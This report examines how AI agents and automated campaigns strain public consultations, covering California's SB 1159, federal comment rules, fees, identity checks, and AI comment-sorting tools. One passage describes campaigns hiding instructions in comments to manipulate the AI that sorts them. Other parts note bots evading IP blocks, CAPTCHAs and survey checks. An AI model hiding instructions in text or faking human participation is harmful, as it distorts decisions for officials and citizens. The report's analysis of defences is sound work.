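Schmitz and colleagues judge the effects so far to be moderate. They found overworked staff and requests for bigger budgets, but less strain than earlier mass comment campaigns caused, and they think a collapse of services is unlikely. Some coverage made the findings sound worse. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reported a warning that public authorities will soon run out of capacity unless they act quickly. Schmitz and colleagues' main worry is instead that governments in a hurry will impose fees and other barriers that keep out people with good reason to write.

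In most of the cases, the surge came from ordinary users acting in good faith. If a disabled man claims a benefit he was always entitled to, the office's extra work is needed for the benefit to finally reach him. Schmitz sees the surge as a rare opportunity to redesign services, and TNO treats it as a reason to modernise them.

This argument is stronger for benefits than for consultations. A valid claim is worth making even if ten thousand others are identical, because each claimant needs the money, whereas identical comments add little to a consultation. A consultation on a bus timetable might draw comments from 2,000 residents instead of the usual 200. If the new commenters include night workers whose journeys the authority never counted, the planners have more to read but a better chance of getting the timetable right. If the extra 1,800 residents send a chatbot's general thoughts on public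 transport, they are acting in equally good faith, but they make a night worker's comment harder to find.

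## What laws and agencies have done, and whether it works

On 17 February 2026 the Los Angeles Times published its investigation of the emails to Southern California's air-quality board. The next day State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159, a bill on AI and public participation. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), nobody in either house voted against it at any stage. The governor signed it on 30 September as chapter 863 of the 2026 statutes, and it should take effect in January 2027.

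### California's SB 1159

California's participation laws give rights to a "person", an "interested person" or a "member of the public". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from these terms in seven statutes. Two give access to public and legislative records, and two require state and local bodies to meet in public. The other three govern state regulations and hearings, environmental reviews, and coastal planning. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026) shows that the bill's first version also covered the Political Reform Act, which regulates lobbying, but legislators later dropped that part.

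An AI agent therefore can't request a record or comment on a regulation in its own right. That may change little, because no agency treated AI as a person before, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledges in *SB 1159* (2026).

An exception added in June matters more to citizens. It lets people use AI, including autonomous agents, for their own dealings with government if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The exception doesn't require them to read what the agent sends, so a Californian in the porter's position could probably let her agent comment under a standing permission.

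The Act doesn't define "ordinary participation". One comment on a bus route is surely ordinary, but an agent that checks every consultation might send 60 comments a year, which hardly anyone has done by hand. If 60 is too many, the exception protects people only while their agents do little more than they could have done themselves. The Act also doesn't specify what an agency should do with the excess comments. The exception mentions only natural persons, so it is unclear how it applies to a union or residents' association that uses an agent.

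A separate section forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a natural person dealt with a government agency. This covers agencies generally, not just procedures under the seven statutes, and it comes close to the distinction between delegated and fabricated messages. But it has three gaps:

- It covers only AI, which the Act defines as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A simple script that sends the same answers 90,000 times, as the vaping bots may have done, probably falls outside that definition. If CiviClick's chief executive is right that his firm used no AI in Southern California, the ban wouldn't have covered the campaign that prompted it, although other fraud laws might.
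- It sets no penalty of its own.
- It concerns false participation and not false opinions. An agent that misstates its principal's view doesn't break this rule if she authorised it to comment.

Agencies may check for AI with the free detection tools that another California law requires large AI companies to provide. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these tools cover audio, images and video made by each company's own systems. They might expose a fake witness on a video call, but they won't show whether AI wrote a letter.

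#### The arguments for and against

Associations of cities and counties supported the bill because they feared that automated messages would overwhelm their staff and crowd out residents. Records requests are the strongest example. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159* (2026) estimates that a motivated person might file dozens a year, while an agent could file thousands in an afternoon. For each request, staff generally have to search for documents and remove sensitive material.

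Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy feared that officials would dismiss unwelcome speech by saying "you're not human, you're an AI". People might then have to reveal who they are to prove they are human, although California lets them speak at a local meeting under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition worried that the bill would hinder researchers who use AI to send the same records request to many agencies and compare the replies. Both groups said that agencies can already ask people to narrow a burdensome request.

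The June amendments resolve part of this objection, because using AI no longer puts a person's right to take part in doubt. But the Act gives officials no procedure for deciding whether a human is behind a message, and the sender no special way to appeal. The researcher who files many requests may still exceed "ordinary participation".

The legislature justified the exclusion partly by finding that participation laws presuppose participants with consciousness and moral agency. Corporations have neither, yet they are still "persons" under several of those laws. A better reason to treat corporations differently is that identifiable people run a corporation and can answer for what it submits.

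### The federal rules

Federal agencies have no equivalent of SB 1159. The Administrative Procedure Act requires them to respond to significant comments, but not to check who sent them.

The Administrative Conference of the United States is a federal body that studies agency procedure and issues nonbinding advice. Its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) advises agencies to use software to group duplicate mass comments, and suggests that they post one example and accept a single submission with many signatures. For computer-generated comments, it advises them to use human-verification tests and to flag or separate any they identify. It also advises agencies to let people have comments falsely submitted in their names anonymised or removed, even after the deadline. If an agency relies on such a comment, it should publish a version without the name.

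This advice works well for stolen names, but its rule for computer-generated comments is outdated. The Administrative Conference of the United States defined such comments as those whose substance came from software. In 2021 that mostly meant bots. Today it could include a letter that the porter's agent drafted from her interview and that she approved. An agency that followed the advice might store her letter separately from other people's comments.

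Organisers who follow the advice on joint submissions can no longer add their signatories to the total displayed on Regulations.gov, because the site has closed the loophole that Marcum and Haddad found. Verifying the signatures would have avoided this problem.

In April 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) began looking for consultants to study how agencies process comments, including their use of AI. On 26 October it asked the public for evidence. Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) gives a fee of at most $25,000 and a final meeting in December 2027 or June 2028. New recommendations are therefore at least a year away, and agencies won't have to follow them.

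### Fees and limits

A fee is the simplest form of *friction*, meaning any burden that reduces how many people submit comments. Ireland charges €20 to comment on a planning application. The broadband industry's fake comments on net neutrality cost about 50 cents each, so a fee like this would have made them more than forty times as expensive. But a developer could still buy 500 messages of support for €10,000, and an agent can pay by card as easily as a person can.

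Fees also deter people with good reasons to write. For the porter, €20 is more than an hour's pay. After Ireland introduced a €15 charge for freedom of information requests in 2003, requests for non-personal information fell by about three-quarters. Ireland abolished the charge in 2014.

A rate limit restricts how many messages one source can send in a given time. Organisations that submit comments to Regulations.gov by software can send 500 an hour with each access key. A campaign can therefore send 20,000 comments in 40 hours with one key, so the limit protects the website from a sudden surge but barely restricts a campaign that starts early. A limit per person, like the one implied by SB 1159, would restrict campaigns more, but only if the agency can tell people apart. Otherwise, a campaign could invent another sender whenever it reached the limit.

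### Identity checks

People who sign a citizens' initiative online in Finland first log in with their bank details or another strong form of identification. Such checks block submissions from invented people and make it much harder to use someone else's name. They also exclude people without the right documents, and may frighten a tenant who wants to criticise a landlord or an employee who wants to report an employer. An agency could reduce that fear by having a separate service confirm that the sender is a real resident without giving the agency the sender's name.

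Agents can still take part if the agency lets people delegate to them after passing the check. Tax offices already allow this for human representatives. An American taxpayer, for example, can sign a form that names an accountant and lists the taxes and years the accountant may deal with. The porter could prove her identity once and sign a digital permission that names her agent, covers transport consultations and expires after a year. Her agent would attach it to each comment, and the transport authority's software would verify the signature. No public body seems to use such a system for consultations yet.

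A signed permission shows that a person authorised the agent, but not that they read the comment or agree with it. A campaign could offer gift cards or prize draws, like those in the net neutrality case, to get people to sign permissions they hadn't read. The damage would be limited if permissions expired quickly and covered only narrow subjects, and if the person who signed received a copy of every comment.

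An agency that can't check every sender could contact a random sample. Detecting that a campaign contains fabricated messages is much easier than estimating their share, which the Southern California case showed is hard to do from a handful of replies. If one message in five is fabricated and 20 randomly chosen senders all reply, the chance that at least one denies sending the message is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. The agency could then investigate the campaign's organiser.

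### Blocking by address and testing for humans

Websites often block an internet address that sends too many messages. This stops careless programmers, but Max Weiss apparently got round such a block in his Medicaid test by switching addresses. Blocking can also shut out people who share a connection, such as staff using a hospital's wifi. It is particularly bad for legitimate agents, because if a provider runs 10,000 citizens' agents from one data centre, their comments arrive from a few addresses in quick succession, much like the bot responses to the vaping consultation.

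Tests such as CAPTCHAs, in which visitors pick out traffic lights or tick a box, have a similar fault. They check whether a human is at the keyboard, but a person who has authorised an agent to act for them may not be there. Someone faking comments can pay people to pass the tests, and capable AI agents can increasingly pass them too. The tests can therefore block the porter's agent and let through a well-funded person who is faking comments.

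### Batches and forms

Officials can save a great deal of reading by grouping identical comments, since they can read each unique text once and still record how many people sent it. Cadmus' *Artificial Intelligence for Processing Public Comments* (2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency received about 120,000 comments on a proposed limit on certain chemicals in drinking water, of which about 1,700 were unique.

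Dismissing a whole batch unread is riskier, because one person in a form-letter campaign may have added a sentence about a flooded cellar that nobody else knows about. Authorities in Germany and Japan have dismissed some responses unread, according to the survey by Schmitz and colleagues. Software that shows officials only the text that differs from the template would catch the added sentence. But campaigns can defeat simple matching by having a model reword every letter, and letters from honest agents can end up in a batch because they happen to be alike.

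Officials also need to distinguish copied comments from fake ones. In 2021, Free Press's *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* warned that the Conference's draft might present genuine mass comments as a disruption. The final text states that widespread participation is not itself a problem.

Structured forms, such as the one in the vaping consultation, replace an open letter with tick boxes and short answers. They cut reading time and prevent 40-page submissions, but they don't stop fabrication, since a program can tick boxes even more easily than it can write. They can also exclude information that officials didn't think to ask for. A form about the 4 a.m. bus might have questions on how often people travel and what fare they would pay, but no space for the porter to mention that the passenger counts stop at midnight. One open box with a limit of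 300 words would solve that and add little reading time.

### Sorting comments with AI

When officials can't read everything, they increasingly have a model do it. Several US agencies are using or testing AI to manage comments, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analyses them with a generative tool, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The UK government built its own tool, Consult, which works roughly as follows:

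1. A language model reads the answers to one question in batches and proposes themes for each batch.
2. It merges overlapping themes into a shorter list.
3. Officials edit and approve the list.
4. The model reads every answer again and assigns it one or more themes.
5. The software counts the answers under each theme, and officials check the results.

The first live test, in 2025, used a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers that drew over 2,000 responses. The government reported an F1 score of 0.76, which combines the share of the tool's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found. If both shares are 0.76, about a quarter of the labels are wrong and the tool missed about a quarter of those it should have assigned. The true performance may be lower, because officials reviewed labels the tool had already suggested, and people readily accept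 plausible suggestions. But human analysts also disagree about themes, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target.

Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The government said this took about two hours and cost about £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. If those 22 hours were all the staff time, the experts had less than two seconds per response, so they must have relied on samples. Planners around Cambridge needed 11 minutes per submission, and at that rate reading everything would have taken over 9,000 hours. The saving is probably worth some mislabelled answers when the goal is an overview of what people care about.

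#### What theme counts leave out

An overview of themes is much less useful for finding the one comment that exposes a mistake. Suppose 1,400 people ask the transport authority for better night buses, and the porter makes the same request but also points out the missing passenger counts. The tool could correctly file her comment under "better night transport", and the report would show 1,401 people under that theme without mentioning the missing counts. The omission wouldn't lower the F1 score, because the label on her comment would be right.

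In notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency could break the law if its AI model misses a significant objection and the agency doesn't respond to it. The model's mistake would be unlikely to excuse the agency. Former federal officials quoted by SEJ warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI, and *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

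Agencies could test for this directly before using a tool, since the published F1 score can't replace such a test. Staff could add 50 invented comments, each with a different factual point, to a copy of an old consultation and count how many of those points reach the final report. They could also have the model make a separate list, apart from the themes, of every claim that contradicts the official documents, for a person to read.

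#### When machines read what machines wrote

Agents can adapt their writing to the AI tool that reads it. In the budget experiments by Anthis and colleagues, longer messages and specific percentages had more influence on the AI that wrote the budget. A campaign could spread one complaint over five themes so that it looks like five concerns, or hide an instruction in a comment telling the model to treat that comment as important. Developers can make models more resistant to hidden instructions, but haven't eliminated the problem.

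Details can disappear even when nobody cheats. If the porter tells her agent that a man followed her along the canal the last time she walked home, the profile might record that she "feels unsafe walking at night", the letter might mention "safety concerns", and the sorting tool would add one to a theme called "safety". The official would learn that 312 people mentioned safety, but not that there is a problem by the canal. The agent would also have expanded her short account to 300 words, which another model would then shorten. Attaching her own words to the comment, and letting officials search and read them, would avoid much of the loss.

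### Declaring and registering agents

California already restricts bots that hide what they are, but the law covers only attempts to deceive people in order to sell something or influence an election, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee. A separate bill, AB 410, would require bots to identify themselves before they interact with someone. It was still in committee when the Senate committee heard SB 1159 in April.

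Requiring people to declare AI use doesn't stop fabrication, because someone willing to invent a citizen won't declare the AI either. The requirement burdens honest people, whose letters officials may then discount. "AI helped write this" is also too vague, since it covers both a corrected spelling mistake and a comment sent on behalf of someone who has never seen it. A better declaration would state who authorised the message and whether that person read it.

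Registration like that of professional lobbyists in the United States would suit companies that run agents for many people. A registered provider could give the agency a contact, keep records of permissions and accept audits. In return, its agents could skip the CAPTCHA and use an approved connection. Dishonest operators would stay off the register, so agencies would have to check unregistered mass campaigns more closely. They would have to do this without turning away individuals who built their own agents.

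### Comparing the responses

A good response should stop fabricated messages and still let citizens use agents they have authorised. Most current measures were designed for other purposes, such as saving time or keeping a website running.

| Response | Stops fabricated messages? | Leaves authorised agents free to submit? |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Only low-budget campaigns | Yes, for people who can pay |
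| Rate limit without identity check | Hardly | Up to the limit |
| Identity check with signed permission | Most of them | Yes, for people who can pass the check |
| IP blocking or CAPTCHA | Only crude ones | Often not |
| Batch dismissal | No, but it reduces the effect of copies | Not if agents write alike |
| Structured form | No | Yes, but may leave out their best point |
| AI sorting | No | Yes, but rare points may disappear |
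| Declaration of AI use | No | Yes, if officials don't discount it |
| Registration of providers | Only if agencies also check unregistered campaigns | Yes, if registration is optional |

An identity check with a signed permission works best, but the burden isn't justified everywhere. Petitions need a strong check, but a regulator looking for errors in a cost estimate could accept anonymous comments and group the duplicates. An agency could verify comments that rely on personal experience only when they might affect its decision.

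### Asking a random sample instead

Officials can find out what the public thinks by polling randomly chosen residents instead of counting submissions. A campaign can't influence such a poll by sending officials more letters. A poll of 1,000 residents estimates the share who support a proposal to within about three percentage points, provided that those who answer resemble those who don't.

In a citizens' assembly, a small random group hears evidence, discusses it and then gives a view. Ireland convened 99 citizens before its 2018 referendum on abortion. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, organisers wrote to 30,000 households, about 1,750 people volunteered, and a computer selected 110 who matched the population on characteristics such as age, education and concern about climate change. Only about 6% of the households produced a volunteer, so the members may still have been unusually willing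 to spend weekends on politics. Assemblies also take months and cost far too much to use for routine decisions such as bus routes.

AI agents can interfere with samples too. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the standard checks for bots in online surveys. Sending invitations to randomly chosen postal addresses limits each household to one response. The person who receives the letter could still let an agent fill in the form, but meeting in person prevents that.

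Sampling can't replace consultations, because it easily misses small groups. If 200 of a city's 100,000 residents use the 4 a.m. bus, a poll of 1,000 will include about two of them, and an assembly of 100 has roughly an 82% chance of including none. The authority could recruit extra night workers, but it would first have to know that the bus mattered to them. Its passenger counts stop at midnight, so it might learn this only from a comment like the porter's.
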